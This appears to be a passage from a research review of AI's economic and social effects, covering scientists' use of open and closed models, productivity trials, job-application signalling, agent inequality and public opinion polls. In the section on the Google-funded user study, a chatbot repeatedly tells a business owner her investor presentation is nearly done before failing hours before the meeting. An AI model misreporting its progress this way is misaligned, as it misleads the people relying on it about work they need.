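Scientists are a useful group for comparing open and closed models, because many have the skill to run a model themselves and their papers record which one they used. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cited foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many tasks). They separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one. By 2024, about 1.5% of all scientific papers used or customised a foundation model, and 78% of the models that scientists had adopted since 2019 had open weights.

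Scientists mostly chose small models. In 2015 the average model they adopted was 5.4 times as large as the average model being built, because many relied on a few image-recognition systems that were big for their time. But by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times as large as the average one they adopted. Nearly three-quarters of the models they adopted had fewer than a billion weights, few enough for an ordinary computer to handle.

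Trišović and colleagues think the cost and technical difficulty of large models are a plausible reason for the difference in size, which fits the hardware costs of running one. But 62% of adoptions were of models that analyse images, and a biologist who counts cells under a microscope may not need a larger model. The difference in size doesn't by itself show that scientists lacked models they wanted.

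From 2020 to 2023, scientists' use of closed models grew by 423% a year, compared with 24% for open models. Closed models started from a very low level, which makes such growth easier, and open models remained far more common. Much of the growth in closed models came from very large language models, which few laboratories could run themselves. Many scientists evidently preferred a more capable model on someone else's computers to a weaker one they could keep.

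*Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) tracks researchers' use of AI models up to 2025 in 104,226 papers. In the Global South, the share of AI-related papers that relied only on models accessed through a provider rose from 0.4% to 10%, the highest share of any group of countries, while China had the lowest. Researchers in poorer countries used ready-made AI at or above the average rate for all groups, so by that measure they had caught up, but they had also become more dependent on companies that could change the model or cut off their access.

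The models researchers used varied with how they got their computing power. Those who acknowledged free cloud credits from companies were less likely than others to use open-weight models, and no more likely to use AI overall. Those with donated hardware or time on shared supercomputers more often used open-weight models and built on them. Credits may steer researchers towards the company's own services, while donated hardware can run any model that fits on it. But scientists who already wanted a closed model had more reason to apply for credits, and Trišović and Sivaloganathan describe their results only as associations.

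## Who gains from using AI

Danish workers who used ChatGPT were already earning slightly more than their colleagues before it came out, so comparing users with non-users can't show what AI does for people. Experiments that assign the tool at random avoid this problem. In most early experiments, AI helped weaker workers most, but later trials found that who gains most depends on the task. Trials that give AI to only some people can't show what happens once everybody has it.

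### When AI can write most of the answer

Noy and Zhang (2023) set writing tasks for 444 college-educated professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those who had it worked faster, and the quality of their writing rose by about 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 33rd place. The people who wrote worst without ChatGPT gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose company introduced an AI assistant before ChatGPT's release. With the assistant, workers resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The newest and least skilled resolved 30 to 34% more, while the most experienced gained little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar pattern among 758 management consultants, on tasks that AI was good at.

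Employers and professions had already selected these people, so they were fairly alike. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) compared people with very different schooling. They recruited 1,174 Argentine adults and asked each to read an email from an imaginary boss, use several sources of information to find out what had gone wrong in the business, and write a reply. A randomly chosen group had an AI assistant.

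Using AI cut the better-educated participants' lead in scores over the others by about three-quarters, from 0.55 standard deviations to 0.14. Both groups improved a great deal, by 0.83 standard deviations among the better educated and 1.24 among the rest. The better educated still used the assistant somewhat more skilfully, for example by giving it more detailed instructions.

Everyone then answered questions about the same business problem without AI. The less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so using AI had not stopped them from learning. But those who had relied heavily on the assistant did much better only if they had also put effort into the task themselves. People chose how hard to work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result.

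### When people have to act on advice

In a trial in Kenya, an AI adviser seemed to help business owners who were already doing well and harm those who were not. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which recruited 640 owners of small businesses, including poultry farms and fast-food joints. A randomly chosen group could ask the adviser unlimited questions over WhatsApp for free, and the others received a standard business guide. Over the next two months, the adviser had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, and those above it did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss is stronger, and the gain could be due to chance.

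The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the writing experiments. A customer reply is finished once someone has written it, so a weak writer can send most of what the AI produces. The Kenyan adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner had to choose among them and carry them out. If it suggests that a milk seller cut prices, advertise or add new products, the seller has to know the business well to judge whether a price cut is more likely to attract customers or wipe out a thin profit margin.

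In their 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought the weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The version later published in a journal, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, found no such difference in the questions or the advice, and traced the gap to which advice the owners chose to follow. The adviser ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A newer model might give fewer bad suggestions, but owners would still have to choose which suggestions to follow.

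The judgement people need to gain from AI is different from education. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), participants taught themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. AI raised the average score, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. The best predictor was skill in getting useful answers from the AI and checking them. Participants with little of this skill gained little or did worse than they would have without AI. Giving people diagrams of the main concepts made the results more even, so some of the disadvantage may be fairly easy to fix.

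### Doing the work and learning from it

A student can hand in a better essay without understanding the subject any better. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested whether students who use AI also learn more. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students could use AI in half the computer rooms but not in the others. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another about a week later.

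Students in the rooms that allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher on the first test, from a baseline of 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, keeping about 76% of the original gain. In a March draft, Contractor and Reyes put the first gain at 0.25 standard deviations and found no fading, so it is uncertain how much of the benefit lasts.

The gain was largest around the middle of the range of test scores. But when the researchers grouped students by their earlier grades and admission-test results, the stronger students tended to gain more than the weakest. AI might therefore widen gaps in what students know while narrowing gaps in what they can produce.

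How students used AI seems to have mattered too. About half of those who used it asked mostly for explanations, and they still had their test gains a week later. About a third had it do the writing. Their first essays were better, but the improvement vanished once they had to write alone. Students chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Other experiments found that AI got in the way of learning. In one, software engineers who learned a new set of programming tools with an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test without it (Shen and Tamkin, 2026).

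### Time and value outside paid work

Many people use AI mainly at home, where no employer measures the results. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses web browsing records from home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Households that had spent more time, before ChatGPT existed, on the kinds of website it could replace were more likely to take it up later. The researchers used this difference to estimate ChatGPT's effect separately from events such as losing a job, which might lead people both to try ChatGPT and to browse differently.

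Households that took up ChatGPT spent far more time on leisure sites and about the same time as before on practical tasks such as education, job searches and shopping. They used ChatGPT mostly alongside the practical tasks, and Blank and colleagues conclude that it made those tasks 76 to 176% more efficient. Their reasoning, as Schubert (2026) explains in *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, is that people who spend more time online would normally do more of everything, so if their time on practical tasks stays flat, they must be finishing them faster.

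The evidence is indirect, since nobody measured how many chores the households finished. The estimated rise in leisure browsing is also suspiciously large, at about four and a half times the earlier level. If time on practical tasks didn't fall, the extra hours must have come from something the data don't cover, perhaps phones or television. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the efficiency figure is too uncertain to rely on. Any benefit also went disproportionately to younger and richer households, which adopted ChatGPT faster.

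Another way to measure the benefit is to ask users how much money they would want to give up AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would go without all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted each sum, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this comes to about $172 billion a year.

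Half of users would have given up AI for about $11, while 12% refused even $500, so the average is a poor guide to the typical user. People who used AI regularly valued it much more than those who seldom did. Income made little difference, and the researchers detected no difference between people with and without a college degree. Among people who already use AI, the benefit therefore seems to depend more on how much they use it than on how much they earn.

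Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from such tools. On these figures, users keep most of the value, even though most of them use closed models from a few companies. That could change if the companies raise prices. The answers were also hypothetical, because nobody had to give anything up.

Another weakness of the question is that each person imagines giving up AI while everyone else keeps it. A student might want $200 to be the only one in the class without a chatbot, yet be happy if the whole class lost it. Adding up such answers overstates what AI is worth to people as a group. Trials that compare people who have AI with people who don't can mislead in the same way, so we also need to look at the effects across the economy when everyone has it.

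### Assistants and autonomous AI

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) presents a mathematical model of an economy in which every firm can rent the same AI. In the model, each piece of work involves a problem, and each person has a knowledge level, z, between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. Someone with z = 0.6 solves 60% of problems and produces nothing on the rest without help.

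The most knowledgeable people therefore stop doing routine work and answer other people's questions instead. Each question takes up a fraction h of the expert's working time, so one expert can support

n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers who each have knowledge z. If h is one half, an expert can support two workers who know nothing, or ten who can solve 80% of problems by themselves.

AI then arrives as many identical copies. Autonomous AI can do the work and answer workers' questions, while an AI assistant can only answer questions. The table shows wages calculated from the model's equations when people's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1, h is one half, and AI can solve 85% of problems. A wage of 1 is the value of one solved problem.

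| Person's knowledge (z) | Wage before AI | With AI as an assistant | With autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (knows nothing) | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 0.85 (same as AI) | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 1 (knows everything) | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

A person who knows nothing can solve 85% of problems with an AI assistant. Because the assistant has no other use and there are more copies than anyone needs, renting one costs nothing and the worker keeps the full 0.85. If the AI can also work autonomously, each copy could earn 0.85 on its own, so a firm has to pay that much to have it answer questions instead. The worker takes up half of a copy's time, which costs about 0.43 and leaves the worker with about 0.43.

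The person who knows everything, by contrast, does better with autonomous AI than with an AI assistant. Autonomous AI lets this expert run a team of about 13 copies of the AI and handle the 15% of problems that the copies can't solve. An AI assistant can't do the expert's routine work, and it competes with the expert as a source of advice. People whose knowledge matches the AI's lose in both cases, because AI makes what they know less scarce.

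Total output is higher with autonomous AI than with an AI assistant, but some of it goes to the owners of the computers, who earn 0.85 for every copy they rent out, compared with nothing in the assistant case. A weaker autonomous AI is worse for the least knowledgeable people. If it can solve only about 43% of problems, it competes with them for routine work but can't help them much, and only the most knowledgeable people gain.

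The model helps reconcile the experiments with some employers' hiring. The customer-support workers and the Argentine participants had AI assistants, and the weaker among them gained most. But Ide and Talamàs cite evidence that firms advertised fewer junior office jobs and more senior ones after ChatGPT's release, which is closer to the autonomous case. Interest rates and other conditions also changed around that time, so the job advertisements are weak support. If AI companies increasingly sell systems that do whole jobs, the early experiments may be a poor guide to who will gain.

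All these wages depend on there always being more work to do. Nobody in the model becomes unemployed, because a worker whom AI undercuts takes a lower wage or moves to another kind of work. Many people who lose their jobs fare worse than that. Cheap AI also can't create more of some things people compete for, such as places at a particular university or flats in a particular street.

### A hundred applicants for ten jobs

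Suppose 100 people apply for ten identical jobs, and the employer hires the people who write the ten best letters. Then all 100 get the same AI tool, and it improves every letter by 15 marks out of 100. The same ten people still get the jobs, and the average applicant's chance is still 10%.

If the tool helps weak writers most, it might instead bring every letter up to 85 marks. The employer can no longer tell the letters apart and has to choose at random. On average, only one of the ten people who would have been hired before still gets a job, and nine others gain jobs at the expense of the nine they replace.

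An applicant still can't safely refuse the tool. In the version where it adds 15 marks, if the fifth-best applicant, whose letter earns 80, writes without it, everyone else whose own letter would have earned more than 65 scores higher. If there are at least ten such people, the fifth-best applicant loses the job. The tool is worth having for each person because the others have it, even though it hasn't created any jobs.

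Job applicants who use AI to write cover letters save time. If a letter takes 12 minutes instead of two hours, an applicant who writes five saves nine hours. But applicants may use some of those hours to apply for more jobs, which gives employers more letters to read without adding any jobs.

If an experiment gave an AI tool to only half of a group of job applicants, the tool would look very effective because that half would get most of the jobs. In any experiment that gives AI to only some people, part of the gain may come from beating those who don't have it, and how much depends on the work. When a support worker solves a customer's problem faster, the customer benefits however many other support workers have AI. With a job application, much of the benefit to one applicant is a loss to another.

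The Argentine experiment happened to include a small contest of this kind. Cruces and colleagues paid participants according to their rank among people with the same level of education and the same access to AI. A third received the full bonus of about $18, a third half and a third nothing. AI raised scores greatly, but the average bonus was the same with or without it.

Something similar to the applicants' example happened on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs such as programming. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined more than five million applications from before and after the change. An average job attracted about 51 bids. The tool made letters fit the job better, especially for people whose earlier letters were poorly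 tailored, and it may have slightly raised its users' chances of hearing back.

Employers soon paid less attention to the letters. The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, including for letters written without the tool. Employers relied more on applicants' reputation scores from earlier jobs, which probably helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get started. Cui and colleagues found no change in the number of people hired or in wages, though their data end about five months after the tool was introduced.

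Freelancers who wrote careful letters by hand and never used the tool thus lost some of their advantage. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, and workers as a group were worse off even though they no longer spent time on letters. The simulation is an extreme case, because some letters will remain informative and employers can find other ways to test people, but it shows that a free tool can leave its users worse off on average.

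### When some people have better or more agents

Every applicant in the example had the same tool, but in practice some people will have better ones. AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. Even if everyone has a basic agent, some people may have one that reasons better, works faster or connects to more databases, and some may run hundreds at once.

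The number of agents someone has can matter as much as their quality. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of finding a mistake in a complicated hospital bill. If ten agents search in completely different ways, the chance that at least one finds it is 89%. If all ten search in the same way, the chance stays close to 20%. Sharp and colleagues cite research showing that groups of varied agents can outperform a single stronger one, but that extra copies of the same agent soon add little. A patient with one agent could therefore be at a serious disadvantage against a hospital that runs many different ones, even if each is no better than the patient's.

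Sharp and colleagues see two main differences from earlier digital divides. Someone with many AI agents is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a better computer. Agents can also deal directly with each other, so the outcome of a negotiation may depend on whose agent is better. These arguments are about where the technology could lead, and Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that most of this has not yet been measured.

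Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a small experiment, measured the effect of model quality. In it, 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without checking back with them. The company ran several versions of the market, and in two of them each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on its best model at the time or on its smallest one.

For the same item, the stronger agents got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers, on average. These were sizeable differences, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. People with weaker agents mostly didn't notice that they had done worse, and they rated their deals just as fair. Of the 28 people who had a strong agent in one market and a weak one in the other, 11 preferred what the weak one had got them.

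The size of the effect may not carry over to other markets, because the participants were colleagues trading things they could do without, and Anthropic earns money by selling stronger models. But if people don't notice such losses, their complaints won't reliably show who is losing.

Open-weight models would remove only part of this inequality, because the number of copies people can run depends on how much computing power they can pay for. Sharp and colleagues also note that companies that control databases, payment systems and other software can decide which agents may connect to them. A cheap agent could still help a great deal with tasks where people aren't competing. For example, someone who is entitled to a benefit but can't face the forms needs only an agent that fills them in correctly, whether or not a richer neighbour has a better one.

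## Whether using AI makes people feel more in control

In Anthropic's trading experiment, people whose weaker AI agents got them worse prices rated their deals just as fair as everyone else did. People's feelings about AI can differ from what it does for them, so researchers have to ask users whether they feel more in control. The answer may depend on the kind of control. An accountant might get more done with a chatbot but have no choice about using it at work and no influence over what AI companies do.

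### An experiment on people with ChatGPT accounts

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) come closest to a causal test in *Rage Against the Machine?*, a study of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom. In July 2023 they asked 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks, and the other 537 to work without it. Everyone improved a rude email about a dispute at work, judged how persuasive two texts for and against a universal basic income were, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law-school admission test. They then gave their views on AI, jobs and politics.

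The last column of the table is the 95% confidence interval, which follows from the standard errors in the paper.

| Statement | Agreed without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 | +3 to +14 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 | +1 to +14 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 | −14 to −2 |
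| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 | −16 to −4 |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me in my job | 19.1% | −2.7 | −7 to +2 |
| I will lose my job because my technology skills are too weak | 9.2% | +0.2 | −3 to +4 |

People who saw what ChatGPT could do liked AI more, and their fear for their own jobs did not noticeably rise. Haslberger and colleagues had expected them to like AI less and worry more about their jobs. Many were still wary. About 58% of the ChatGPT group wanted the government to limit some forms of AI, and about 39% saw AI as a serious threat to humanity.

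People in the ChatGPT group also wanted the government to do more for workers. On a five-point scale, their support for government training programmes was 4.34, compared with 4.13 in the other group. Their support was also 0.14 points higher for guaranteed jobs and 0.13 points higher for unemployment benefits, but these differences could be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues think the ChatGPT users expected to do well themselves but worried about other people, an explanation they had not registered before the experiment. In the journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), they claim only that support was greater for policies that help people adapt, such as training.

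The tasks suggest another explanation. One was about universal basic income, so some participants may have read ChatGPT's opinion of one social policy just before the researchers asked them about other policies.

None of the questions was about how much control people felt they had. The closest was about whether "people like me" would benefit, but someone can expect to benefit from a decision that others made without consulting them.

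The participants were also unusual. To find them, the polling company YouGov asked 34,211 people whether they had used ChatGPT, and only 5,350 (about 16%) had an account. About two-thirds of those who took part were men, and nearly four in five had a degree. Haslberger and colleagues argue that complete beginners might have reacted more strongly, since even the comparison group knew something about ChatGPT. That is plausible for people who had never got round to trying it. But people who avoid AI on principle might react quite differently to being asked to use it, and they were unlikely to have opened an account.

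Participants answered the questions straight after the tasks, so the effects may not have lasted. They may also have changed since 2023, when few employers had adopted such tools. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) notes that people may come to fear more for their own jobs as AI gets more powerful and companies use it more widely. In November 2025 the follow-up research was still being planned. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, already argues that familiarity with AI makes the danger to a worker's own job feel closer. But it compares heavy users with light ones, so it can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of the kind of job people do.

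The experiment also did not vary price or ownership. Everyone already had an account with the same closed service, and the two groups differed only in whether they used it for three short tasks.

### More capable, but no more powerful

People who use AI every day may feel differently from those who have tried it on three tasks. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, ran the study with other Google staff and the research firm Gemic, and Google paid for it. Participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and researchers then interviewed them for about two hours at home or at work. In each country, the researchers also interviewed four participants alongside a friend or relative who could contradict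 them.

Beacock and colleagues use "agency" to mean the ability to take meaningful action to shape the world. Participants reported a stronger sense of agency more often than any other experience. An American repairing a door didn't know the name of one of its parts, so he sent ChatGPT a photograph. A woman in Singapore believed that AI had improved how she wrote and spoke at work, and that she had gained respect and higher pay as a result. Others used chatbots to organise their thoughts, understand their feelings or prepare for an awkward conversation.

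Fewer participants felt better able to deal with institutions. One who did was a parent in Singapore who had known nothing about support for autistic children. The parent learned enough from a chatbot to test whether the clinicians were worth listening to, and no longer felt "out of control". This gave the parent more control over the child's care, but no influence over which services exist or who qualifies for them.

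Participants rarely felt that AI gave them power over the labour market, the government or AI itself. Most were very sceptical about its effects on society, even though they used it every day. Elsa, a German actor and support worker, described "a feeling of powerlessness" about what AI would do. "I can't stop it," she said. "It's just going to happen."

Elsa's case is a problem for the last step of the argument for cheap AI, that people who feel more in control feel less imposed upon. The participants' new confidence was mostly about their own tasks and relationships. People feel imposed upon largely because of decisions others make, and being able to fix a door or write a better email doesn't change who makes those decisions.

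The gains also varied with people's circumstances, with the largest reported by those with unstable lives. One American who worked several jobs and had lost touch with friends and family called her chatbot a "big sister" and credited it with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. A young man in Singapore with a steady job and a strong sense of control over his life used AI often, but only to look things up, and felt no different. Cheap access may therefore matter most to people who have little other help. It also carries risks for them, because participants who doubted their own judgement tended to defer to the chatbot. One woman repeatedly had it rewrite her work emails, then blamed herself for wasting time.

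Feeling more capable is also poor evidence of being more capable. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much in the rest of her life. Other participants feared they were losing skills. One caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb".

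Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a similar result from a July 2026 survey of 5,154 American adults. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded that using AI "appears to increase confidence considerably faster than it increases knowledge". A survey can't establish whether the confidence or the use came first.

The Google study has the same difficulty and others. It had no comparison group, and it recruited only people who used a chatbot every day, so it left out anyone who had tried AI, felt worse and stopped. Beacock and colleagues don't report how many participants felt each way. Google also has an interest in showing that chatbots make people feel capable. The finding that its customers feel powerless about AI is easier to believe, because Google has no obvious interest in showing that.

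### Help that nobody asked for

The man with the broken door chose to consult ChatGPT. People often have less choice, because AI appears in a program they already use, which was part of Dash's complaint about the big companies. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments on how people react to such help.

In the first study, 761 American workers imagined preparing a presentation for a client. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT for help, and others read that a message from ChatGPT had popped up as they worked, offering to take their data and come up with ideas. Two more groups read similar stories about a colleague called Taylor. Participants then rated statements such as "This helper makes me question my competence". Harari and Amir combined the ratings into a score for "self-threat", the sense that something challenges a person's view of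 themselves as good at their job.

The average threat score was 2.37 for people who had asked ChatGPT for help and 2.70 for people who got an unrequested offer from it, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The second group was also less willing to accept help, and rated their likelihood of using the technology again about 13% lower. An unrequested offer from Taylor was just as threatening as one from ChatGPT. But help that people had asked for was more threatening from ChatGPT than from Taylor (2.37 against 1.83), so choosing to use AI didn't remove the discomfort completely.

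The second experiment tested whether it helps to ask permission. Another 571 workers read about an AI add-on for PowerPoint.

| What the add-on did | Average self-threat score |
|---|---|
| Answered the user's request for help | 2.47 |
| Offered help and waited for permission | 2.93 |
| Drafted the presentation without asking | 2.84 |

Waiting for permission to go ahead made no detectable difference. The request itself interrupted the user and perhaps implied that they couldn't manage alone.

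These effects are modest, and the participants were only imagining the situation. A real pop-up might become more annoying with repetition, or people might get used to it. Self-threat also differs from feeling imposed on, since a person can resent a pop-up without doubting their own competence. Still, participants reacted differently to similar help depending on who had started the conversation, even though nothing in the stories suggested that the help cost more in one case than in the other.

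A company that adds a free assistant to its word processor may increase both AI use and irritation. Open weights would not prevent this, because a software company can build an open model into its product and make it just as intrusive. A setting that turns the assistant off would help more. Employees whose managers require them to use AI have even less choice.

### The wish to keep a decision

People who want some say in what a machine produces may need only a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to predict things such as students' test scores, and let them choose between their own predictions and a statistical model's. The model was imperfect but usually more accurate than they were. Many people rejected it when they had to accept its predictions unchanged. Far more chose it when they could adjust the predictions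 slightly, and they earned more as a result. It made little difference whether they could change a prediction by a lot or only a little.

This seems to conflict with Harari and Amir's finding that asking permission didn't help. The results probably differ because the two kinds of control are different. A yes-or-no prompt lets the user accept or reject what the machine offers, while the forecasters could contribute to the result. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants also had to make a prediction anyway, so the model wasn't interrupting them.

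People can control the result of using AI without having the model's weights. For example, a person can edit a letter that a chatbot drafted before sending it, whoever owns the model. Ownership would matter more to someone who wants to stop the model itself from changing.

People also value making a decision for its own sake. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz measured how much. Participants could either make a choice that affected their own and a partner's earnings or let the partner make it. The economists first found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping the choice and giving it up. They then turned both options into lotteries with the same odds and prizes but no decision to make.

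Someone who cared only about money should have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, participants placed about 17% more value on the lottery that matched giving up the choice, so they must have been sacrificing some money in the original game to decide for themselves.

The game involved small sums and a human partner, so the 17% shouldn't be applied to AI. But the principle explains how AI could make people better off without making them feel more in control. Suppose an AI agent chooses a family's electricity contract and saves them $200 a year. They may be glad of the money, but if they enjoyed being in charge of their own bills, they have lost something that the saving doesn't measure. Another family may hate comparing contracts and be delighted to hand the job over. Letting each family choose whether to use an agent would suit both, but that becomes difficult if electricity companies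 design contracts that only an AI agent can understand.

### More users, and no less worry

According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November, while the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. If using AI made people much happier about it and nothing else changed, general opinion polls should have started to show more favourable views after an increase this large.

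Americans have not become less concerned about AI as its use has spread. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. It has hardly moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026, when only 9% were more excited than concerned. Something similar may have happened in Switzerland, where *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) found that people accepted AI less after ChatGPT's launch than before.

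Other pollsters found that opinion got worse in 2026. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans' attitudes improved for two years, then cooled, especially among young adults. Nearly four in ten said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that use was rising while more people thought AI was harming their daily lives and education. Whether opinion has worsened since 2023 or merely stayed poor therefore depends on the question asked, as it did in the computer polls of the 1970s and 1980s.

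Question wording also affects the level of positive views. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), Roser compared five recent surveys. Fewer people report a positive view when pollsters offer a middle answer, which 37% chose in Pew's latest survey. But all five surveys found more negative views than positive ones, so the wording can't account for the overall result.

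Pollsters have also asked about the speed of AI development. This is closer to asking whether people feel AI is imposed on them, because someone else sets the speed. In September 2026, 64% of 2,140 American adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, as Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults wanted the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. But a person could want the government to do this while feeling fully in control of their own chatbot. People could also think AI is moving too fast because they fear an accident, without feeling that anyone has imposed it on them.

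These later results are more pessimistic than those of the British experiment, in which 62% of the group without ChatGPT had expected people like themselves to benefit from AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that more Americans expected AI to affect them personally for the worse than for the better. The questions, countries and years differ, and the British participants had all signed up for ChatGPT, so the contrast can't show that experience has disappointed people. It does suggest that the British participants were unusually optimistic from the start.

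### Heavy users and young adults

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026 what effect AI would have on the United States over the next decade. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 17% expected a positive effect and 42% a negative one. The center also published the answers by age and by how much people used AI.

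| Group | Expected a positive effect | Expected a negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 11% | 46% |
| Light users | 15% | 47% |
| Heavy users | 23% | 34% |
| Aged 18–29 | 9% | 53% |
| Aged 30–49 | 20% | 47% |
| Aged 50–64 | 16% | 36% |
| Aged 65 or over | 21% | 32% |

Heavy users were less negative about AI than light users or non-users, which is consistent with the argument for access. But people who like AI are more likely to use it heavily, which could explain some or all of the difference. Light users were no less negative than non-users. Even among heavy users, more expected harm than benefit.

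The pattern by age is the opposite. Young Americans have been among the quickest to adopt AI, yet they were the most negative about it. Using it might have put them off. A more likely reason is that many are looking for their first job while reading that AI will remove entry-level jobs, which retired people don't have to worry about. Both explanations could be true, and the table can't separate them.

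### Why rising use and falling opinion can go together

The national trend is even harder to interpret, because it combines the effect of using AI with the effect of everything else that happened in the meantime. As a rough approximation,

change in negative views = (effect of use × change in the share who use AI) + effect of everything else

Suppose 46% of non-users and 34% of users have a negative view, and that using AI causes the whole difference of 12 percentage points. If the share of people who use AI grows from 40% to 60%, the share with a negative view falls from 41.2% to 38.8%. If a year of news about layoffs and data centres then makes another 8% of the whole population negative, the share rises to 46.8%.

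A pollster would see use rise by 20 percentage points and negative views rise by 5.6 points. The same national totals would appear if the news had no effect and AI put off 28 in every 100 of its new users. More polls of the same kind would therefore not help to tell the two cases apart, even though wider access improves opinion in the first and damages it in the second.

The jump in Pew's results between 2022 and 2023 has the same problem. ChatGPT gave millions of people their first direct experience of a capable chatbot, but it also prompted many predictions of mass unemployment and human extinction. Many people who became more concerned in those months may have heard a lot about ChatGPT without using it.

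Comparisons between countries seem to count against the argument for access. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* puts the United States among the more pessimistic countries. About 35% of Americans thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 10% thought it was positive, while most thought it was mixed.

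But these countries differ in much more than their use of AI. Rich countries have more office workers whose tasks a chatbot can do. People may associate new technology with rising pay if they live in a fast-growing economy, or with a closed factory if they live in an old industrial town. People in some countries also choose the extreme answers on a survey scale more often than people in others. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole.

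The pattern has exceptions, such as the United Arab Emirates, which is rich and uses AI more than any other country. The poll that Microsoft cited found far more trust in AI there than in the United States. National averages also can't show which people within a country are worried. In the Annenberg survey, heavy users were less negative than other Americans, even though Americans as a whole are more pessimistic than people in most countries.

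Giving access at random would be a much better test. A phone company could use a lottery to give half of a large group of customers a paid AI service, and a year later researchers could ask the whole group how much control they felt they had. Both halves would have lived through the same layoffs and read the same news, so a difference between them would be due to the service. The researchers should ask separately about people's own work, their choice over whether to use AI, and their influence over what AI does to society, because the Google study suggests that the answers would differ.

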